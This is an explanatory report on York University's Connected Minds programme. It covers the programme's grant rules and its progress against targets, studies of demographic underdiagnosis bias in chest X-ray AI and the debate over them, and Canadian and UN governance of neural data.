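# Connected Minds at York University: research on the ethics, fairness and governance of AI and neurotechnology

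## What Connected Minds is and how it writes social aims into its funding

Connected Minds is a Canadian research programme on how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies affect people and societies. Its full name is Connected Minds: Neural and Machine Systems for a Healthy, Just Society. York University in Toronto leads it in partnership with Queen's University in Kingston, Ontario. The programme runs from 2023 to 2030. Its members include engineers, neuroscientists, lawyers, social scientists and artists. Besides AI, many of them work on neurotechnology, meaning devices and software that record or alter activity in the nervous system.

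York University (2023) valued the programme at $318.4 million at its launch (all sums are in Canadian dollars). Of this, $105.7 million comes from the Canada First Research Excellence Fund (CFREF), a federal fund that gives universities large seven-year grants. York received $82.8 million of the federal money and Queen's $22.8 million. The remaining sum, roughly $213 million, comes largely from partner organisations, municipal governments and collaborating institutions, including in-kind contributions such as equipment or staff time. York did not say how much of that is cash, so the $105.7 million is the safer guide to what the programme can spend.

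The programme's central idea is the "techno-social collective", its name for a society made up of both people and intelligent machines. The programme holds that when the two interact on a large scale, effects appear that nobody could have foreseen by studying either alone. Connected Minds' *Our Purpose* lists three tasks in order: understand these effects, predict how new technologies will disrupt the collective, and use the predictions to develop better technology. The second task is difficult because nobody has a reliable method for forecasting the social effects of a technology. Applicants for the programme's small grants must address all three tasks, and anyone who wants to skip the first must explain why the matter is already well enough understood.

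The programme draws its researchers from three areas of expertise, which it calls pillars: society, neuroscience and behaviour, and intelligent technologies. The Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *Connected Minds*, the federal summary of the project, lists three research themes. One is research that starts from the needs of society and the predicted impact of technology. Another is the basic science of social interaction in brains, algorithms and social networks. The last is the design of socially responsible technologies.

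Three people have directed the programme. Doug Crawford, the York neuroscientist who led the grant application, was scientific director from March 2023 to February 2024, according to Connected Minds' *Leadership Committee*. Pina D'Agostino, a York specialist in intellectual property and technology law, followed. Shayna Rosenbaum, a cognitive neuroscientist who had been vice-director, took over on 1 March 2026. A board of directors supervises the programme, and an external advisory board advises it on strategy. All sixteen board members named in a Connected Minds impact report covering events up to January 2025 were senior officials of York or Queen's.

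### From proposal to grant

Team grants are the largest awards and have the most demanding rules. Connected Minds opened the first team grant competition in 2024. Only registered members of the programme could lead a project. Each team needed investigators from all three pillars and at least two outside partners from different sectors, such as a company and a community organisation.

Teams first submitted a short notice of intent, due in May 2024. Reviewers gave 30 per cent of the marks for fit with the programme's goals, 30 for the statement of impact, 30 for the strength and diversity of the team, and 10 for the development plan and budget. They did not score research methods at this stage, so a team with a good experiment could be rejected for describing its social value vaguely.

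The teams that got through had to hold at least one co-creation workshop by November. Co-creation means designing research with the people it is meant to serve, from the start of a project. The programme paid up to $10,000 towards the workshop and deducted the sum from the eventual grant. By the time of the workshop, each team already had a title, an abstract, a list of investigators and a statement of impact. Some partners therefore joined after the project had been outlined, though they could still change a good deal.

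Full applications followed in December. Quality and originality carried 30 per cent of the marks and feasibility 10. Four other criteria carried 15 each:

- co-creation, together with plans for putting the findings to use
- the team and its partners
- "return on investment", which includes the chance of winning further grants, contracts or licences
- equity and diversity

Co-creation and equity together counted as much as the quality of the research. That is a real commitment, but it means a proposal can lose to a scientifically weaker one.

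In answering the equity questions, applicants explain whether sex, gender and other kinds of diversity bear on the study, and how the work will affect underrepresented groups. The programme's equity committee has launched an "EDI Research Considerations Tool" (EDI stands for equity, diversity and inclusion) and a guide for trainees preparing applications. A separate procedure, the Affirmative Action Selection Process, concerns who the applicants are. According to the Connected Minds self-identification form, applications that reviewers rank as exceptional proceed without further selection, while those ranked as fundable enter a second stage in which staff can reorder the list to meet the programme's goals for representation.

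Then there is the Social Impact Assessment, the most distinctive part of the process. Applicants write up to 500 words on each of five subjects:

- how they will monitor and reduce harm
- how they will account for diverse populations and prevent bias
- environmental effects
- how they will earn public trust
- intellectual property, including Indigenous rights to traditional knowledge and the framework that will govern the project's data

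The Social Impact Assessment has no separate score, but it can delay funding. If a highly ranked project that develops technology does not satisfy the reviewers, the programme withholds the money until they accept a revised version. University research ethics boards must also approve a project before it can spend anything, but they are mainly concerned with the people who take part in a study. The assessment covers what a finished technology might do.

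It has two weak points. The guidelines list subjects to think about but set no threshold of harm at which a project must stop, so a committee has to judge what is adequate. And in the small-grant competition, under the rules that Connected Minds updated in January 2026, only projects that develop new technology have to complete it. A team that puts an existing AI system to a risky new use seems to be exempt.

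The Indigenous Advisory Circle can veto any project related to Indigenous research, however high the project's score. It reviews every project that concerns Indigenous Peoples, lands or territories, at both the notice of intent and the full application. Its members are Elders and Knowledge Keepers (people whom a community recognises as holders of its traditional knowledge), other community members, young people and scholars.

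The programme also reserves at least 20 per cent of its funding for Indigenous research, although the wording of the criteria varies. The 2024 team competition set the money aside for a proposal that was "Indigenous-led and focused". In York University's *Connected Minds awards inaugural seed grants* (2024), the reserve is for projects that are Indigenous-led or "community-guided". On a generous reading, "community-guided" would cover nearly any co-created project.

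At least three members of the programme's research committee and two outside experts review each full application for a team grant. The Leadership Committee, made up of the directors and the heads of the programme's committees, makes the final decision.

### What the grants are worth

| Award | Maximum | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Team grant | $1.5 million | 3 years |
| Seed grant | $75,000 | 2 years |
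| Prototyping award | $20,000 in phase 1, $50,000 in phase 2 | |
| Postdoctoral fellowship | $70,000 a year, plus $8,500 a year for research and networking | 2 years |
| Travel award | $10,000 per visit | |
| Knowledge mobilization fund | $5,000 per activity | |

Seed grants fund new, often exploratory collaborations, and the programme normally awards six to eight per round. Each project needs only one co-investigator from a second pillar and one outside partner. For 2026 the programme prioritised three subjects: the effects of AI on thinking and behaviour, civilian technologies that could also serve security purposes, and Indigenous data sovereignty, meaning the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their communities, lands and knowledge.

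The impact report lists the maximum team grant as $1 million, which cannot be right for the first round. The call for proposals allowed up to $1.5 million per grant and $7.5 million in total, and in 2025 five teams shared exactly $7.5 million, so each must have received the full $1.5 million. The $1 million figure may be a mistake or a cap meant for another round.

York University's *Connected Minds awards $7.5M in grants to advance technology* describes the five projects:

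- *When People Talk, Listen Completely*, under Claire Davies and Shital Desai, develops communication tools and workplace guidance to help people with speech impairments find and keep jobs.
- *Creative Collectivities*, under Laura Levin and Michael Wheeler, uses theatre, virtual reality and AI to study how groups behave and how technology might bring people together on fairer terms.
- Hossein Kassiri and Gavin Winston lead the design of a wearable device that records brain activity, so that people with epilepsy can monitor their condition at home.
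- *Biskaabiiyaang*, under Maya Chacaby and Rebecca Caines, is an Indigenous-governed virtual world for learning Anishinaabe language and culture.
- *Co-creating Intelligent Neuro-Technologies for Healthy Aging* (CINTHeA), under James Elder and Vincent DePaul, develops socially assistive robots and mobile health assessments with older adults.

If Biskaabiiyaang filled the Indigenous reserve, as seems likely, the programme met its 20 per cent minimum to the dollar.

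Three of the five teams have a leader whom the impact report also lists as lead or vice-lead of a programme committee. This overlap is hard to avoid when a programme draws its committees from its own members. It makes the two outside reviewers more important, even though the rules bar anyone named on an application from reviewing in the same round.

### Targets and counts

The programme promised 35 "strategic" faculty hires and a training scheme with 385 trainees. By early 2024 it had 14 research-enhanced hires. These are professors whom the programme appoints or supports, and they receive extra research money and often time off teaching. The impact report lists 20, and *Where Ideas Meet Practice*, Connected Minds' account of its 2026 retreat, includes three more. The total of 23 is about two thirds of the target, with four years left.

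How close that is to 35 depends on what counts. A year after the launch, York's own news service, YFile, described the commitment as 35 hires, research chairs "or equivalent levels of support". York has since announced at least ten research chairs funded by Connected Minds. Adding ten chairs would bring the total to 33, or fewer if some of the chairholders are already among the 23. But most people would not count giving a chair to an existing professor as a hire.

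The number of trainees is further from its target. The impact report gives 73, about a fifth of the target, after nearly two of the seven years, though this may count only those enrolled at the time and so understate the running total. The numbers of scholars and partners have grown faster. The impact report gave 270 academic members and more than 50 partners. In July 2026, York University (2026) reported more than 300 scholars and more than 90 partners and collaborators when it announced a partnership on technology governance with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. The announcement gives no figure for trainees.

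### Do the rules change the research?

There is some evidence that they do, nearly all of it from people inside the programme. At the 2026 retreat, the epilepsy team reported that feedback from a patient organisation, Epilepsy South Eastern Ontario, had influenced the design and testing of its device. According to Queen's University, Davies and her colleagues learned from their workshops how much people with speech impairments differ in how they communicate. Michael Kalu, one of the research-enhanced hires, says the time off teaching made room for repeated meetings with Black and other racialised older adults about a wearable device for mobility.

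Scott Baker, education manager of the Nokiiwin Tribal Council, which works on Biskaabiiyaang, told Connected Minds that the partnership should be a model for other universities because the researchers were "not extracting from us". His praise is stronger evidence than a researcher's would be, since the council has its own interests to protect, but it appeared in a promotional series.

These accounts are believable, but they fall well short of showing that the rules made the difference. Researchers who already work closely with communities are the most likely to apply to a programme like this one, and some would have held the workshops anyway. Better evidence would include how many Social Impact Assessments the reviewers sent back, what changed in the revised versions, and whether the Indigenous Advisory Circle has ever used its veto. The programme's public accounts of its grants include none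 of this. Even if the review process had never blocked a project, outsiders could not tell whether it was working because applicants prepared for it or was just a formality.

An independent judgement of Connected Minds should exist by now, or soon. The Canada First Research Excellence Fund's *Performance and Financial Reporting* requires every programme to report at its midpoint against targets it set in advance, and the fund can end the grant if progress is unsatisfactory. *Updates from TIPS* (2025), slides from the Tri-agency Institutional Programs Secretariat, the federal office that runs the fund, set March 2026 as the date for these reports. A separate panel visits each of the eleven programmes funded in the same competition, a board then compares them, and a steering committee decides. The result for Connected Minds does not seem to be public as of early December 2026.

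The other available evidence hardly counts as outside assessment. YFile reported that the Secretariat commended the programme's progress after a site visit in the first year, but that is York's account. The fund's published evaluation dates from January 2021, two years before Connected Minds began. The programme also has its own Performance Monitoring Committee, whose lead told Queen's University about plans for a framework to examine the programme's impact.

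### Whose work is it?

Membership costs Connected Minds little, and its more than 300 scholars bring their other grants and earlier publications with them. The programme can therefore cite a great deal of research that it did not fund. The impact report, for instance, features nearly $1 million in federal funding that Chacaby secured for Biskaabiiyaang before the project received its team grant.

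A published study can be connected to the programme in three ways, and the distinction matters for judging what the money has achieved. First, the programme may have funded the study. Researchers must acknowledge Connected Minds funding in their publications with the grant number CFREF-2022-00010, so a reader can usually check. Second, the author may be a research-enhanced hire, in which case the programme supports the person but may not have funded the study. Third, the author may be a member who used other funding, in which case the credit belongs to the author and that funder. The following sections state the connection for each piece of research.

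## Bias and fairness: what the researchers measured and built

Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari, a research-enhanced hire in York's Lassonde School of Engineering, studies algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how well or how favourably a system treats different groups. Werb's profile of her for York, *Computer scientist investigates fairness in healthcare and imaging diagnostics*, traces her interest to her own medical misdiagnosis, which took two years to resolve.

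Her best-known study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in December 2021, before Connected Minds began. Connected Minds supports her now but did not fund this study. A York University promotional page misleadingly credits the study to the Lassonde School. Seyyed-Kalantari was a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI research centre, from 2019 to 2022, according to York University's *Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari*. The paper lists those two institutions and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

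### Whom the models missed

*CheXclusion* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues, 2020) had already compared how often X-ray models detect disease in patients of different sex, age, race and insurance type. The gaps were smallest when the researchers combined data from several sources. The 2021 study looked at one error, calling an ill patient healthy. If a hospital uses a model to decide whom a doctor sees first, this error delays care more than a wrong diagnosis would, because the patient goes to the back of the queue.

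In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues used three public American datasets: MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital (371,858 images), CheXpert from Stanford (223,648) and ChestX-ray14 from the National Institutes of Health (112,120). They trained DenseNet-121, a neural network with 121 layers, on each dataset and on all three combined. The network received the images but no other information about the patients. It learned to predict the disease labels and a "no finding" label, which applies when an image shows none of the listed diseases.

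The underdiagnosis rate of a group g is the share of its ill patients whom the model labels as healthy:

underdiagnosis rate(g) = P(model predicts "no finding" | patient is ill and belongs to g)

The study counted images, not patients, and some patients had several images. The paper also calls this quantity the false-positive rate for "no finding", which is confusing because a "positive" here means that the model found nothing wrong.

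Overall accuracy can hide a large difference in this rate. The numbers below are invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 |
| Ill patients | 180 | 20 |
| Ill patients labelled healthy | 18 | 8 |
| Healthy patients labelled ill | 54 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Underdiagnosis rate | 10% | 40% |

The model classifies 92 per cent of patients correctly in each group, but it misses illness four times as often in group B as in group A. The overall accuracy is the same because the model raises more false alarms in group A.

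In the Boston data, the only set for which the team had race and insurance information, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for patients who were female, under 20, Black, Hispanic or insured through Medicaid, the US public programme for people on low incomes. The rate was often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than white women. Rates were highest among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid, but the smallest combined groups did not consistently have the highest rates.

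The paper plots the rates in charts but doesn't give the size of the gaps in its text. The omission matters because a gap of two percentage points calls for a different response than a gap of twenty. The confidence intervals come from training the same model five times on the same split of the data, so they capture random variation in training but not in which patients ended up in the test set.

Women and younger patients also had higher rates in the Stanford data and the combined data. In the National Institutes of Health data, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, though the over-80 group contained only 37 "no finding" images, and the hospital admits only patients whose illnesses it is studying.

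The study used stored images, and nobody's treatment depended on the result. In Werb's profile, however, Seyyed-Kalantari says wrongly diagnosed patients were "sent home without further assessments". That could happen if a hospital relied on such a model.

### Model, data or cut-off?

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that the experiment could not show whether the models were fair.

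One objection is that the 2021 study used the same cut-off for everyone when turning the model's score for each image into a label, but groups differ in how often they are ill. In the Stanford data, 9 per cent of images from Black women over 40 carry the "no finding" label, compared with 21 per cent for Black women under 40. Given such differences, Bernhardt and colleagues would expect a single cut-off to produce unequal error rates even if the model reads everyone's images equally well.

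They also doubted the labels, which software had extracted from radiologists' written reports. When the software's labels were compared with radiologists' own annotations, its F1 score was as low as 0.76 for "no finding", where 1 is perfect. If doctors had underdiagnosed some group, the same mistakes would be in both the training and the test data. A model that copied the doctors' bias could then look fair, and correctly detecting an illness the doctors had missed would count as an error.

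In *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) added that people have to rule out other differences between the patients before they attribute a gap to the group itself.

Seyyed-Kalantari and her co-authors published a formal reply in 2022, though they had anticipated much of the criticism in their original paper. They agreed that the labels might be biased and called for audits. On disease rates, they argued that a patient wrongly classified as healthy is worse off whatever the statistical cause. That is right, but a hospital cannot use it to work out what to fix. They also pointed out that separate cut-offs for each group require knowing the patient's group, become unreliable for small groups, and multiply quickly when several characteristics matter at once.

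The results also depend on the measure used. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that, among patients the model labelled "no finding", women and younger people tended to be ill less often than men and older people, because fewer of the young patients were ill to begin with. When groups differ in how often they are ill, no imperfect model can equalise all of these error rates at once. Somebody has to decide which error matters most, and missed illness is a sensible choice for a triage tool.

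The objection about labels is the hardest to answer. Only better labels, from experts or from confirmed medical outcomes, would settle it.

### Do newer models still show the gaps?

They do, although the newer evidence changes the likely explanation. None of it comes from Connected Minds.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) mainly tested CheXzero, a model that learns from X-rays paired with written reports instead of disease labels, which can be biased. It still underdiagnosed women, younger adults and Black patients more often in the Boston data. The gap between women aged 18 to 40 and women over 80 was about 20 percentage points. On a Spanish dataset, the difference between the sexes exceeded 5 points for 31 of 48 findings, and the difference between the youngest adults and the over-80s exceeded 20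 points for 45 of them.

The same researchers compared CheXzero with three radiologists and found larger gaps between patient groups in the model's results than in the radiologists'. This comparison helps show whether AI would make existing care less equal. It covers 666 images from Stanford and 5,323 from a Vietnamese dataset, but only the Stanford data include race. If the Stanford sample resembles the full dataset, about 36 of its images came from Black patients, too few to say much about race.

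Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, come closest to settling the argument about cut-offs. They built 117 chest X-ray classifiers on nine publicly available image models and compared race groups separately within the Boston and Stanford hospitals. For each classifier, they measured ranking, which is how often an image with the disease scores higher than one without it, and the error rate at a shared cut-off.

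They found no statistically significant difference in ranking between race groups in any of the 117 classifiers at either hospital. However, false alarm rates differed significantly between race groups in 107 classifiers in Boston and 54 at Stanford. The median gap between the highest and lowest group was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the disease in Boston and 6 at Stanford.

False alarms are the opposite of missed illness, the error in the 2021 study, and no race difference in missed illness reached significance within either hospital. But groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed illness, as in the invented example above. Among Boston patients under 40, the classifiers detected disease in a median of 50 of 100 affected images from Hispanic patients and 70 of 100 from white patients. The test data included only 552 Hispanic patients, so a real gap could easily fail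 to reach significance.

Bernhardt and colleagues were probably right, then, that much of the problem with race lies at the cut-off. Their explanation fits age less well, because ranking itself differed significantly between age groups in 64 of the 117 classifiers. There is also support for Mukherjee and colleagues' point about confounding, since most of the insurance gaps lost significance once Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age. However, the 2021 study had already left out Medicare patients, who are mostly older, because of possible confounding by age.

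Balancing the training data by race did not help. The median race gap in false alarms was 9.6 points with balanced data and 9.3 points with a network whose weights were random. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest checking the cut-offs before retraining a model, but they did not test any adjustment. They cite Lotter, who reduced a race gap in underdiagnosis by setting a separate cut-off for each standard X-ray view. A hospital can do this without knowing the patient's race, which makes the method attractive.

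### From X-rays to language models

Seyyed-Kalantari told Werb that when she presented the 2021 findings, radiologists asked how they could be "unfair to a patient that we have never seen". In 2022, she and a larger team showed in *The Lancet Digital Health* that AI models can identify a patient's race from medical images alone. Yang and colleagues later found that CheXzero could do this too, while radiologists did barely better than chance. A model that can detect race could use it as a shortcut when predicting disease, but the ability to detect race does not prove that the model uses it this way.

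Her group at York, the Responsible AI Lab, has continued this work. Its *Publications* list includes a 2026 paper titled *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*. Insurance type is a rough indicator of income, so even a healthy patient's X-ray seems to contain some information about social position.

As a possible remedy, three 2025 papers led by Gebreyowhans Bahre use Google's X-ray foundation model, a large model that other developers can adapt, to turn each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A smaller classifier then learns from the embeddings. Lotfinia and colleagues tested classifiers that work the same way and still found race gaps, which is a reason for caution, although they did not test Google's model.

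The lab also generates synthetic X-rays, an approach with some outside support. Rehman, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-synthesized Chest X-rays improve fairness and diagnostic performance*, found significantly smaller gaps between demographic groups after training on synthetic images.

Much of the group's newer research is about language models, and Connected Minds has funded it directly. York University's *Connected Minds awards second round of funding* describes a seed grant for Seyyed-Kalantari to design tests of how language models treat people of different race, gender, religion and social status. Two of the lab's 2026 papers examine whether such tests can be trusted. One measures how far different bias metrics and models agree, which matters because a good score on one test means little if another reasonable test ranks the same models differently. The other finds fault with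 the common method of filling sentence templates with different groups.

A 2025 paper from the Responsible AI Lab concerns taarof, a Persian code of politeness in which people may, for instance, refuse an offer before accepting it. The lab reports that language models fail to capture such norms. It has won $700,000 from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, to work on dialect bias under an AI safety programme.

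### Building fairness in

Bias can begin before anyone trains a model. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 systematic review, classified the sources of bias that researchers had reported and found that the largest share, 38 per cent, concerned how the data represented patients. The most frequently reported sources do not necessarily cause the most harm.

Hossein Kassiri and Gavin Winston are using their team grant to design a wearable epilepsy device that addresses bias at the sensor. The device is a cap that records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). Thick or tightly curled hair can keep electrodes away from the skin, and a standard cap fits some heads badly. If the signal is poor for some patients, changing a cut-off later will not recover what the electrodes failed to record.

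According to Connected Minds, the team will fit the cap to the individual and design it for different hair types and anatomies. Chips in the device will run AI that detects abnormal activity and forecasts seizures in real time. Forecasting is much harder than detection because the device has to recognise a seizure before it starts.

These are design aims, and the announcement contains no measurements of signal quality or seizure detection, so it cannot show whether the cap works equally well for everyone. Researchers could test this by comparing missed seizures and false alarms across hair types and head shapes. An average for all wearers could hide the problem the team wants to solve. Home recording also raises questions about the privacy of brain data, which the next section discusses.

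Ozzy Mermut, a York scientist, has a seed grant to study a related problem in devices that use light. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs light, so these devices may give less accurate readings on darker skin. Mermut plans to build artificial tissue with different amounts of melanin and measure how devices respond. The design is good because the researchers can change the pigment and hold everything else constant, which no study of hospital records can do. York University describes the plan but gives no results.

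Alvine Belle received the first Connected Minds prototyping award to develop CiteFair, a tool to counter gendered citation bias in computing. This bias is researchers' tendency to cite women's work less than comparable work by men. Citations influence hiring, promotion and grants, so a small bias can add up over a career.

The Connected Minds impact report announces the award and the purpose of CiteFair, but does not explain how the tool works or report any test of it. Any such tool needs a way to determine authors' gender, and guessing from first names produces errors, which are likely to be worse for some languages and for non-binary people. The tool also needs a benchmark for fair citation in a field where most authors are men. A convincing trial would give the tool to some authors and not to others, then compare their reference lists and check whether the added papers are relevant.

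## Privacy, data rights and the governance of AI and neurotechnology

Hossein Kassiri and Gavin Winston are designing a cap that records brain activity at home for people with epilepsy. Such a cap could collect far more data than an occasional hospital test. The patient wants it to detect seizures, but an insurer or employer might also want to know about them, and a researcher might later find something in the recording that nobody was looking for when the patient agreed to wear the cap.

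Such recordings are neural data, which the United Nations (UN) defines broadly as data about the structure, activity and function of the nervous system, according to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026). What the data reveal depends on the device. According to Burns (2026), in *The need to build governance rails for AI and neurotechnology*, companies already market headsets for gaming, education and workplace monitoring that collect data on attention, fatigue and emotional state. The headsets estimate these states from a noisy signal, and a wrong estimate can do as much harm as a correct one if an employer believes it.

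Andrew (2025), in *Delivering Responsible Neurotechnologies Governance*, treats access to the content of people's thoughts as a future possibility, but also raises a problem with consent that already exists. Many brain signals are involuntary, so people who agree to a recording can't control what goes into it as they could by leaving a question blank on a questionnaire.

In 2024 the NeuroRights Foundation, an advocacy group, reviewed the privacy policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies. Burns reports that only one placed meaningful limits on sharing data with third parties. Burns adds that later coverage put the figure "even higher", at 29 of 30 companies with apparently unrestricted access to users' data, but this looks like the same result reversed. The review covered only written policies, so companies may do less with the data than their policies allow.

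### How Canadian law treats brain data

According to Burns, Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), covers neural data only as a kind of biometric data and has no separate category or consent rules for them. This is an awkward fit because biometric data such as fingerprints matter mainly for identifying people, whereas the worry about brain data is mostly what they reveal about someone the company has already identified.

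On 15 June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-36, which would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. According to the law firm Osler's guide, *The Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act (Bill C-36)* (2026), the examples listed in the bill's definition of "sensitive" information include health information, genetic information, and biometric information that can uniquely identify a person, but not neural data.

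A recording from the epilepsy cap would surely count as health information, but a gaming headset's estimate of how well a player is concentrating is harder to classify. The list is open-ended, and the general test is whether a person has a heightened expectation of privacy, so a regulator or court could well include brain data. But it might take a dispute to settle the question, and Parliament could remove the doubt by adding brain data to the list.

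The bill would help in other ways. It covers information that a company infers about someone, so a headset maker's guess that a user is depressed would count as personal information. Companies could face penalties of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, whichever is higher. At present, the Privacy Commissioner mostly investigates and makes recommendations that companies don't have to follow.

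However, the bill excludes employee information in provincially regulated workplaces, where most Canadians work. It applies only to commercial activities and to staff in federally regulated businesses such as banks and airlines. If a factory made its staff wear headsets that monitor fatigue, they would have to rely on whatever protection their province offers.

Enforcement would also move from the Privacy Commissioner, who is independent of the government, to a new commission whose members the cabinet appoints. Parliament of Canada's *C-36, 45th Parliament, 1st session* (2026) shows the bill at second reading in late July, with no debate yet. Rijo's *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns* (2026) reports that it was still undecided on 19 September. In *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), Parliament Audit expects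 the bill, if passed, to take effect only around 2030, the year Connected Minds ends.

Canada has no general AI law either. The previous privacy bill, C-27, would have created an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but it died when the government prorogued Parliament in January 2025, according to Legal 500's *Canada tables Bill C-36*. The new bill has no companion AI act, but it would give people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions and a chance to contest them in writing. A separate bill, C-34, would regulate social media and chatbots.

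Pina D'Agostino, the York law professor who directed Connected Minds until early 2026, was more optimistic in McCann's York profile, *Advancing socially responsible technologies*. According to the profile, D'Agostino sees Canada as a world leader in responsible AI. The grounds given are the federal money for Connected Minds, a new ministry for AI, and a voluntary code of conduct that D'Agostino expected legislation to follow. None of the three gives people harmed by an AI system a way to seek redress. D'Agostino also wants governance in place before new technologies cause trouble, but Canada has already missed that chance with consumer headsets.

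D'Agostino's own "nightmare" comes from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which parents buy robot friends for lonely children and the better-off ones pay for genetic enhancement. That world would be unfair even if everyone had consented to everything and data protection were perfect, because privacy law doesn't govern who gets a technology or what it does to family life. Other York scholars work on related questions. Teshager Dagne studies the governance of emerging technologies, Ian Stedman studies public policy, and Sachil Singh studies race, surveillance and datafication, the practice of turning people's lives into data.

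### What other governments have done

Burns reports that Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect neural data and mental integrity, and that California and Colorado have changed their privacy statutes to cover neural data explicitly. A constitutional right binds later governments, but it is broad, and courts have to work out what it requires of a company selling headsets. The two American states instead put brain data under rules that companies already had to follow. Canada could take a similar approach by amending Bill C-36.

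There is also an international standard, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted in November 2025. In September 2026, Burns called it a draft that Canada had yet to adopt, but that description was out of date. A UNESCO brochure dates the adoption to 11 November, while Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* gives 12 November, the day it came into force according to Smedley (2025).

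The recommendation covers neurotechnology from design to disposal and addresses research organisations and companies as well as states. It is not legally binding. UN News (2025) describes it as guidance that countries can base national policies on, so Canada still has to decide how much of it to put into domestic law.

### Does brain data need rights of its own?

Some advocates think human rights law has not kept up with neurotechnology. The Neurorights Foundation (2022) found "a wide array" of gaps in protection, but its proposals were fairly modest: a common approach across the UN, further interpretation of existing treaties, new non-binding instruments and a code of conduct. A UN report on privacy went further and urged states to develop a specific regulatory framework for neurotechnology and the data it produces, according to JURIST's *Lack of international model law for neurotechnology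 and neurodata raises privacy concerns* (2025).

Others would rather apply the rights people already have. In April 2025 the UN Human Rights Council asked its Advisory Committee for guidelines on how to do this. *Guiding principles for states on human rights* sets out how existing rights apply to different types and uses of neurotechnology. This approach has practical appeal because courts already apply the rights to privacy, freedom of thought and a fair trial, and have decades of case law to draw on.

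Police in India have used Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling since the 2000s, according to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026). A suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about a crime while software looks for signs that the suspect experienced the events. In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled on a related brain-wave test, along with polygraphs and questioning under drugs. It held, without needing a special right over brain data, that forcing any of these techniques on a person breaches the constitutional protection against self-incrimination.

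Testing with consent remains legal after the ruling, however, and some suspects ask for it in the hope of clearing their names. It is doubtful how freely they can consent while facing prosecution. Protection against self-incrimination also does not stop companies from selling brain data.

Another difficulty with a special category is that a camera or a person's typing can also suggest tiredness. If the law restricted that inference only when it came from a headset, companies could switch to cameras. Bill C-36 handles this rather well because it covers inferences whatever their source.

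Still, a stored brain recording differs from a guess about tiredness because better software may extract things from it in ten years that nobody can extract today, so the person recorded can't know what they are agreeing to. The same is true of a DNA sample, and the bill already lists genetic information as sensitive. Listing neural data beside it, with strict limits on storage and reuse, would deal with most of the problem in the private sector. A new human right seems to add little there, though it might help against the state.

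### The UN report and the programme's statement

States are the main concern of *Human rights in the administration of justice*, the report that UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed to the General Assembly on 27 August 2026. The Assembly had asked in 2024 for a study of neurotechnology in justice systems. Inside BCI counts ten recommendations to states and describes the most important:

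- Prohibit compulsory or coercive uses, including brain-based lie detection, attempts to decode thoughts or memories, and neuromodulation, which alters brain activity.
- Keep neural data out of evidence if officials obtained them through torture or in violation of freedom of thought.
- Allow other uses only with informed consent that the person can withdraw, and with access to an independent lawyer.
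- Require independent scientific review of any brain-based evidence, including whether the method suits the population concerned.
- Give neural data the highest level of legal protection and limit their sale and reuse.

The recommendation on scientific review connects with the work on bias, since a headset that works well on average could still work poorly for a particular defendant.

The report discusses consumer devices because courts and police might obtain the data they record. In a passage quoted by Global Issues, Guterres warned against treating brain signals as "direct indicators of thoughts, intentions or truthfulness". The University of Ottawa's *UN report cites Professor Jennifer Chandler’s research on neuroscientific evidence in law* summarises the report's account of Canadian cases. Judges there have considered neuroscientific evidence in criminal and civil cases, including decisions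 about the end of life, but have not treated it as decisive.

The recommendations are non-binding and have no timetable, so their effect depends on who adopts them. Connected Minds responded in early November with *Advancing Neurotechnology Through Responsible, Human-Centred Innovation* (2026). The statement notes the "worldwide interest" in the report but mostly describes the programme itself. It presents the federal grant as a significant example of Canada's commitment to innovation with safeguards, and stresses co-creation with healthcare providers, policymakers and people who have neurological conditions.

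This is a disappointing answer from a programme with so many lawyers and neuroscientists. A research grant doesn't safeguard people, and workshops with patients won't reach the suspects, defendants and prisoners the report also concerns. A clear position on coercive brain testing, or on adding neural data to Bill C-36, would have been more useful to Canadian legislators.

### The partnership with CIGI

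The programme may yet take such positions through its partnership with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario. York University announced the partnership on 28 July 2026 as a 16-month pilot, which would end around November 2027. The partners want to connect work on UN standards, Canadian legislation and practical guidance for regulators and industry.

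They promise a framework that others could reuse for different technologies, along with policy documents and communication tools for policymakers, regulators and companies. They also promise to position Canada as a global leader, a goal that can't be verified. The announcement names no publication, deadline or budget.

There is still time to influence some of the rules on neurotechnology. UNESCO's text is finished, but the UN still has to turn several sets of recommendations into something states will follow. As of late July, Canada's Bill C-36 had not reached committee, where members of Parliament usually amend a bill's wording. A short submission proposing that they add neural data to the list of sensitive information would be a concrete result that is easy to judge.

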